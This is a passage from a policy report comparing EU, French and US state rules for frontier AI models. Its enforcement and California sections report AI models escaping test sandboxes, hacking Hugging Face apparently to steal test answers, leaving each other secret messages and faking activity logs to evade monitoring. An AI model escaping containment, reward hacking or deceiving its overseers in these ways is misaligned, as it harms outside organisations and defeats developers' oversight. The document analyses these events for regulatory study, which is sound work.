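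The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's General Court and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A challenge can take years. The Commission fined Google in 2017 in a competition case about its shopping service, and the Court of Justice gave its final judgment in 2024. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend an order, so the Commission could still keep a model off the market while the judges considered the case.

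### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers took effect shortly after two serious security incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 31 July, two days before the powers began, Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

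The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, each was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with the copyright rules. Some of the most advanced developers had to answer questions about security, outside evaluators' access to models and monitoring after release.

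Virkkunen wouldn't name the recipients, but she told Euractiv that some providers hadn't received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among them, since Regnier said in September that the Commission was in close contact with both. He also said of the incidents that "it is high time for these providers to get their house in order," and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

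The Commission's approach to the two companies hardened in October. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

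Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Journalists have often called this an investigation, which is fair in the ordinary sense, but the Commission has not publicly opened the formal proceedings that can end in a fine for breaching Article 55.

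### Whether the Act covers accidents during testing

The two companies may have a good defence. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers whom Stanciuc and Constantin cite argue that this exemption prevents the Commission from acting on the summer's incidents, because both happened during tests.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support because it expressly covers risks from a model's development. Samwald and colleagues also expect developers to manage risks both before and after a model reaches the market. It would be strange to require an assessment of development risks but ignore what happens during development.

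Still, the exemption is broad, and Article 55 could refer to the further development of models already on sale. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory to gather data. An agent that accidentally escapes and attacks another company's servers doesn't fit this definition well, even though it affects the real world.

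Much may depend on whether the models involved were already on the market when the test went wrong, because the exemption is much weaker for those that were. Even if a model was still unreleased, the Commission could ask whether the incident exposed a weakness in how the company manages the risks of its released models, for instance in its containment or monitoring. This is probably the Commission's safer argument, because it doesn't require a court to apply Article 55 to an unreleased model.

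If the companies are right, the EU's rules have a significant gap. A developer knows least about a new model's abilities during its first tests, and the summer's incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before its release. To narrow the exemption, EU legislators would have to pass a new amendment to the Act.

### Older models and the Digital Omnibus

Older models are not yet subject to full enforcement. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Meta therefore has almost eight more months for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The delay matters more for open-weight models, because copies can stay in use for years, than for commercial services, where developers often replace their models.

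The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, didn't change this timetable. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to 2027 and 2028. In its original proposal, the European Commission noted that the duties for general-purpose models already applied, whereas most of the high-risk rules had yet to take effect. Cornelißen confirms that the Omnibus delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text of Article 53, which marks every passage that the Omnibus amended, shows no changes.

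The Commission had also proposed that the AI Office supervise AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Such a change affects who supervises the finished product, but not the four duties that Article 55 attaches to the underlying model.

Because of the postponement, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules, while the developer of the model inside that software can already face a fine over systemic risks. Applying the rules to the developer first is defensible because it has far more resources and its mistakes could spread to thousands of products.

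### Criticisms and replies

Critics have good reason to call the rules vague. For example, the Code's measure on risk scenarios calls for an "appropriate" number with an "appropriate" level of detail and gives no minimum. Samwald and colleagues answer that methods for making models safe are still developing, and that developers should be free to use a better method than the one officials had in mind. Schuett and colleagues make the same argument for principles over detailed rules, and it is reasonable for a young field. But vague rules will make fines harder to defend. A company that wrote three scenarios can say that three seemed appropriate, and the Commission would have to explain to a court why three were too few.

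Meta's complaint about burden has a weaker basis. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* says the Code's stated purpose is to help providers meet existing obligations without adding new ones. Legally, it adds none, because signing is voluntary. In practice, a company that declines still has to produce comparable evidence, and the Commission will probably compare its methods with the Code. But the Act itself requires most of that work. Only a few wealthy companies have to do it, and the Code allows simpler methods for smaller ones.

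Staffing is a more serious problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) gives a broader count of 40 people working on AI safety. These teams have to read frameworks and model reports from several of the world's richest technology companies, follow up on incidents and, if necessary, test models whose abilities change every few months.

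The Commission can get outside help from its scientific panel, from the lead scientific adviser it has appointed for model testing, and from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September. But most of the panel's members have university jobs, and ENISA's expertise covers only some of the risks. Independent experts will also be hard to find, because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and the Commission must consider any contract an expert has had with a provider in the previous year.

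The hardest criticism to answer is that the system relies on developers to assess themselves. The developer defines the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

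The Act's defenders can reply that developers know their models best, that the Code calls for outside evaluators, and that a company risks a large fine if it misleads the AI Office. But the fine deters a company only if officials can find out that its answers are false. The Commission already has the legal power to access a model and repeat the developer's tests, though it has not publicly done so for any frontier model. Even one evaluation that checked a developer's published results would answer the critics better than another round of questions.

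## France: European law, a national institute and a home developer

France has no frontier-model law of its own because the EU's AI Act already covers the developers of such models, including Mistral AI, the Paris company that is the EU's best-known model developer. The European Commission supervises these developers. French authorities supervise most uses of AI, enforce other laws that apply to developers, and pool their testing expertise in a national institute, INESIA, which has no power over companies. The French government accepted this arrangement reluctantly, having tried in 2023 to keep binding duties for models out of the Act, partly for Mistral's benefit.

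France probably couldn't pass a general frontier-model law. The EU AI Act's recitals say that member states may not restrict the development or sale of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it, so a French law requiring a licence before release could be challenged in court. The main exception is for AI systems used only for defence or national security. The Act doesn't apply to these, so France can set its own conditions for the systems its armed forces use.

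### What is left to French authorities

A French regulator that suspects a general-purpose model doesn't comply with the Act can ask the Commission to use its powers, but it can't fine the developer under the Act's model rules or order changes to the model. The regulator's authority covers the products that companies build on the model, such as a hiring program that a company in Lyon sells. Under a scheme the government proposed in September 2025, the consumer-protection directorate, DGCCRF, coordinates the national regulators.

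Other laws give French authorities more direct power over developers. The data protection authority, CNIL, can fine a company that trains a model unlawfully on personal data. In March 2024 the competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments to news publishers, partly because Google had used their articles to train its chatbot without telling them. Paris prosecutors searched the offices of the social network X in February 2026, in a criminal inquiry that covers Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes produced by its chatbot, Grok. None of these laws requires a developer to check before release whether its model could help someone attack a power grid.

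France also has a say in how the European rules develop, through its seat on the board of national representatives that advises the Commission and its vote in the Council of the EU. But if the Commission used its power to change the compute threshold (European Commission, 2025), France would need the support of a large majority of member states to block the change in the Council.

### INESIA

The government launched INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025, days before the Paris summit. As Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* explains, its mission is to bring together bodies that already existed. It has four members:

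- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government unit that gives regulators technical help with digital platforms

The prime minister's defence and security secretariat runs INESIA together with the economy ministry's directorate for business. INESIA is not a separate legal entity, and the government announced no budget for it at its launch. It can't demand access to a model, delay a release or impose a fine. If a developer refuses to cooperate, INESIA has to persuade it or turn to an authority with enforcement powers.

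*Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government strategy document from France's Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, calls the institute a first in Europe. Britain's institute is older, so the claim could be true only of the European Union.

INESIA at least didn't have to start from nothing, because it used existing bodies. LNE (2025) says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in fields such as language processing, image processing and robotics. Much of that experience will carry over, because a good evaluation of any system needs reliable measurements and test data that the developer hasn't seen. But checking how accurately a program transcribes speech is very different from trying to elicit a dangerous ability that a model's developer has trained it not to display. ANSSI's knowledge of real attacks is probably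 more useful for that, at least when the danger is a cyberattack.

INESIA's founding brief covers systemic risks to national security, support for AI regulation, and the performance and reliability of models. Its best-documented tests are joint exercises with foreign institutes. In a Singapore-led exercise published in 2025, France and eight other participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including French, Farsi and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to see whether the models would, for example, assist with crimes or disclose private information. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and automated grades didn't always match human ones. Another exercise tested AI agents for fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity risks. These exercises helped the institutes improve their methods, but INESIA does not appear to have published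 a safety check of a new frontier model.

INESIA could still provide the Commission with outside testers. But an INESIA test of Mistral would raise doubts about its independence, because the economy ministry helps run the institute and is also responsible for promoting French industry. Tests of a French developer would be more convincing if evaluators from another country ran them.

### From opposing model rules to simplifying them

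By the autumn of 2023, the European Parliament and most governments were close to agreeing on binding duties for the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper, they proposed regulating the uses of AI and leaving developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct. Developers would have published model cards describing their models' capabilities and limits, and would at first have faced no penalties for breaking a code.

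Mistral, then only a few months old, had argued for much the same approach. Cédric O, one of its co-founding advisers and shareholders, had been France's digital minister until 2022 and was now a prominent critic of the draft Act. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared models to programming languages. Criminals can write malware in C, he argued, but nobody regulates the language for that reason, so the law should deal with the malware.

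The comparison was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now. A capable model can supply the skill needed to break into a computer to someone who lacks it, which a programming language can't do. Mistral advertises that Large 4, its newest flagship model, solves 93 per cent of Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from security competitions.

France lost the main argument when the deal of December 2023 imposed binding duties on all general-purpose models and heavier duties on those with systemic risk. But the deal also included concessions that suited Mistral, such as lighter documentation rules for open-source models. President Emmanuel Macron complained days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. French officials kept pressing for changes until 2 February 2024, when the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text. Later that month Mistral announced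 a partnership with Microsoft, which angered members of the European Parliament who had heard for months that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American companies.

After the Act became law, its French critics tried to delay and simplify it. In July 2025, Mensch was among dozens of European executives who asked the Commission to delay the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses by two years. The Commission refused to delay the model rules, and Mistral signed the Code of Practice that same month. In November 2025, the French and German governments asked for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules only. The Digital Omnibus delayed those rules by 16 months for uses such as hiring.

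In November 2023, France wanted no binding duties on models. By February 2026, Macron was defending the European rules against American criticism at the AI summit in New Delhi, where he presented Europe as a safe place for innovation and investment. This is consistent with his support for simplification, since the French government can accept the Act's basic structure and still want fewer forms and later deadlines.

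### The argument for protecting a home developer

Defenders of the French position argue that if European companies and public services run on American models, a decision in Washington or San Francisco can cut them off. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes Mistral's pitch to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. A hospital that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them during a cyberattack even if the developer changes its terms. A closed model may also refuse to help the hospital's security staff. Mistral reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on one test of reproducing and repairing software flaws because they declined the task.

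Another part of the argument is that the same rules burden smaller companies more, because writing a safety framework or hiring outside evaluators takes a similar amount of work whether a company has €500 million in revenue or €50 billion. Mistral's *European AI*, a set of policy proposals, calls for simpler administrative procedures and for measures to attract researchers.

The dependence is a stronger argument for public investment than for weaker safety duties. Mistral's main disadvantage against OpenAI or Google is having far less money and computing power, which an exemption from testing wouldn't change. It did raise €1.7 billion in September 2025, in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, so it is not a struggling start-up.

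Exempting model developers could also hurt other European businesses. A small software company that builds a medical assistant on another company's model can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, but under a law that covered only uses, it would be responsible for the result. For this reason, associations of small technology companies wanted model developers to share that responsibility in 2023.

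The French state also has an interest in Mistral's success, because the public investment bank Bpifrance has a stake in the company and the armed forces ministry is a customer. A report on the national AI strategy, available from the government information site Vie publique, puts state investment in AI for 2023 to 2025 at €1.1 billion and criticises the government for launching that phase of the strategy without a prior evaluation. A government with this much invested may find it hard to judge the risks of a French model impartially, which is a good reason to leave that judgment to the Commission.

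*'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mensch told CNBC the safety debate was a cover for his American rivals' negligence and that Mistral would not slow down. He may be right that the summer's escapes from test environments came from carelessness. But Article 55 is meant to prevent such carelessness, so his criticism supports enforcing the article.

### Is Mistral Large 4 a systemic-risk model?

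Mistral opened Large 4 to the public as a preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. It is unclear whether the company treats it as a model with systemic risk. Mistral's *Models*, an index of its technical documentation, lists Large 4 by name and date. Mistral labels both its previous flagship, Large 3, and Medium 3.5, from April 2026, a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. Large 4 is bigger and more capable, so its status can't be inferred from those labels. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, and an entry for Large 4 there would answer the question.

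The Act's threshold is 10^25 training operations, so Large 4's total parameter count doesn't show whether the model exceeds it. Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model with, according to Mistral, 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, it would have reached the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. Mistakenly using the total parameter count would lower that figure to 1.6 trillion tokens and make the model seem certain to be far above the threshold.

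Mistral's older Large 2, from July 2024, has only 123 billion parameters, but all of them are active, so training it took about two and a half times as much computation per token as training Large 4. Epoch AI estimates that training Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the European threshold, though it rates the estimate's precision as low.

Mistral's launch announcement gives the number of chips used to train Large 4, which allows another rough estimate. It used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that:

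3,800 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10^23 operations per day

At that rate the cluster would pass the European threshold of 10^25 in about a month, or in two months at half the efficiency. Training runs for flagship models often last longer, so Large 4 is probably above that threshold. It is probably below California's threshold of 10^26, which would take about ten months to reach. The estimate would change if Mistral used lower precision or only part of the cluster. Mistral also says it gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of the weights, which adds to the total.

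If Large 4 is above the European threshold, Mistral could still argue, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but presents no systemic risk. To support the first argument, Mistral could cite its own comparison with Claude Opus 5.5, in which human graders preferred Large 4's code only 22 per cent of the time. But Mistral also advertises that the preview ranked among the top five models in the world on an independent cybersecurity index, which would make its case harder.

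The second argument might work better. On the same index, the final version of Large 4 scored 51 per cent, behind two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 57 per cent and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56. If attackers can already download a model as good, Large 4 may add little to the danger. A regulator should be wary of this reasoning, because every developer except the first could use it. Even if Large 4 turned out to be below the threshold, the Commission could still designate it because of its capabilities.

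Mistral has published a fair amount about what the model can do, including benchmark results, user documentation and the weights. Mistral says that during the preview it let cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and unnamed state authorities test a version with fewer restrictions. It also reports that the final model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests in three public test sets, but that figure applies only to the model as Mistral supplies it. A model report under the Code would also have to take into account versions that other people retrain, though the public might never see the full text.

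Mistral has been less open about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave it no points on whether it discloses the main sources of user data in its training. The Act requires a public summary of training content even for open-source models.

Because Large 4 is open-source, Mistral has few duties beyond that summary and a copyright policy unless the model is classified as having systemic risk, in which case all the Article 55 duties also apply. But an order to stop distributing the model would not affect copies that people have downloaded since 29 October. The Commission's best opportunity to prevent harm was before that date, including the 23 days when the public could use Large 4 only through a service that Mistral controlled.

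## California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to take reasonable care that the models themselves were safe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that closely resemble SB 53, and Illinois also requires outside audits from 2028. In SB 53's first year, state officials concluded that it didn't require OpenAI to report the summer's attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general has not publicly brought a case under the law.

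### SB 1047 and the veto

Both houses of the California Legislature passed the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in late August 2024. Its central duty required developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Courts use the same standard of care in ordinary negligence cases. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer couldn't release the model or put it to ordinary use in-house.

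A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have looked at the quality of its safety plan, whether it followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of developers with similar models. A developer could therefore have followed its plan fully and still lost the case because the plan was poor.

The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down a model promptly, including any training under way and every copy they controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's detailed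 regulations.

The attorney general could have sued for damages and asked a court to order a developer to change its conduct. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model with training compute costs of $200 million, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and then $60 million.

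OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) warned that smaller models could be just as dangerous and complained that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting. The first objection is a reason to cover more models, while the second is a reason to require less of those already covered. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting and might have to act without Congress, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

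To supply that evidence, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of academic experts, who published it in June 2025. They recommended greater transparency and more third-party testing, an approach they called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others (2026), explains the reasoning. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public unprotected. A disclosure law gives legislators evidence for better rules later. The Carnegie report's authors are close to the law they discuss. One, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the governor's expert group and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports.

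Scott Wiener, the San Francisco senator who wrote SB 1047, already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. On 9 July 2025 he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding transparency duties drawn from the experts' recommendations. A California Assembly analysis from that month lists two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among the bill's opponents. The bill then lost its audit requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, says industry lobbying weakened the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as good for both innovation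 and public safety.

### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, excluding falls in a company's share price. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

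The framework has to cover ten subjects. Besides the usual danger thresholds and safeguards, these include protecting unreleased model weights from theft and the risks of using models in-house. But SB 53 only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. On outside testing, for example, a developer could write that it brings in experts when it considers them useful.

The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why.

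A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that most large developers already publish with a new model. The report can come out at the same time as the model, so officials have no chance to object beforehand.

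Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. Cal OES restates this duty on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. The summaries are confidential, and internal use doesn't trigger a public report. Cal OES has no express power to demand the tests behind the summaries.

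SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also can't make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. If a company's tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the company can't tell the public otherwise. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time, so an honest mistake in interpreting the tests wouldn't normally break the law.

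Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the full version on request. SB 53 has no equivalent, so the attorney general would have to rely on general investigative powers or a lawsuit.

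The whistleblower rules protect employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it and brief directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to an action such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

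These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects engineers outside the safety team who report a suspected violation of the law. It may not protect them if they report a danger that breaks no law, which is quite possible when companies write their own standards.

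Only the attorney general can enforce the developers' duties. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A smaller company above the compute threshold has to publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

### What California gave up

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Developer follows its own framework |
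| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop the model | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incidents to report | Events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm | Mostly events that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage |
| Remedies | Damages, court orders and penalties | Penalties |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of training-compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
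| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Employees who work on critical risks |
| Computing providers | Identify large customers | No duties |
| State body | Board of Frontier Models | Department of Technology advises the legislature |

SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in one respect. It lets the attorney general seek a penalty as soon as a large developer breaks its own framework, even if nobody has been hurt, whereas SB 1047 reserved its main penalty for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

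### The first year

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta had all already published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the new requirements and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Separating the two makes it clear which promises are legally binding, but it also lets a company make its more ambitious promises in a document that SB 53 doesn't require it to follow.

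In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having a high level of cyber capability. The group said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level in case the model behaved deceptively or sabotaged work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it hadn't found in this one. The attorney general has not announced any action over the complaint.

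The allegation was possible only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its account of the model. But OpenAI had also written the disputed sentence, and could then explain what it had meant. Although a court might interpret the sentence differently, OpenAI will follow its own reading until a case reaches one.

The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its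 own models.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm

The Hugging Face attack is not known to have injured anyone, and nothing suggests it caused damage on the scale of a billion dollars. Only the fourth kind of incident could therefore apply, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

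The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, and only when a test was designed to draw out deception. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that, according to the research nonprofit METR, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

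Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their findings later that month. The office may have had other grounds, such as a judgment that the deception didn't materially increase catastrophic risk or that the models were below the compute threshold. But the case for a report became stronger after Snow spoke, and the office has not publicly explained how it applied the fourth definition.

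Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, if the models were large enough, because the bill counted a model's autonomous behaviour as an incident when it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, argues that the vetoed bill could also have led to measures that prevent such escapes. This is harder to judge, because although an annual audit might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, the flaw the models used was previously unknown.

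The public can't tell how well the rest of the reporting system works, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must each publish an annual report with anonymised totals. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

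Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that his office was already building an AI accountability programme, though the interview was prompted by a different case, about sexual images generated by xAI's chatbot. Bonta can use SB 53 without showing that the attack was a reportable incident. OpenAI's framework must describe how the company manages the risk that a model used in-house will evade oversight, and failing to do what it described could itself be a violation.

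In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had once opposed the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request came little more than a week before the end of the legislative session, and no amendment to SB 53 appears to have passed in 2026. AB 1, Assembly member Bauer-Kahan's bill for the new session, would lower the compute threshold.

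### New York and Illinois

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, with amendments in early 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Annual |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

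New York's RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53 when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for a repeated violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought the text close to SB 53.

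New York gives developers less time than California does to report most incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that large developers must also keep the state informed about their ownership and business details, and that New York can make detailed rules under the act. This rulemaking power may be New York's most important addition, because the state could use it to clarify vague duties without a new statute.

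Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and most other accounts. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini says the framework and audit duties take effect later. The delay for frameworks should make little practical difference, because California already requires the same companies to publish them.

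The main change in the Illinois law is that large developers must hire an independent third party each year to check their compliance. This requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of its report. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns companies that the law adds to an emerging patchwork of state rules.

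Illinois does more to protect whistleblowers than New York, whose act has no provisions on them, but not much more than California. Davis Wright Tremaine also credits Illinois with going beyond California here, citing its anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, but SB 53 already requires all three.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests why a legal right to an audit could be useful. OpenAI voluntarily gave METR and Redwood Research access and set the terms. Mission Local reports that the researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to study how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had responded. An Illinois auditor would have to check compliance even if the company objected.

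But auditors only confirm that companies comply with their own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask each new model 200 questions about making pathogens. The auditor can check that the developer asked all 200 and recorded the answers honestly, but the developer could pass even if the questions were too easy to reveal anything. The developer also hires the auditor, and Illinois has no licensing system for firms that do these audits.

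Companies rarely build a separate model for each state, so customers and officials elsewhere can also learn from one state's audit. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

### Whether companies are writing their own rules

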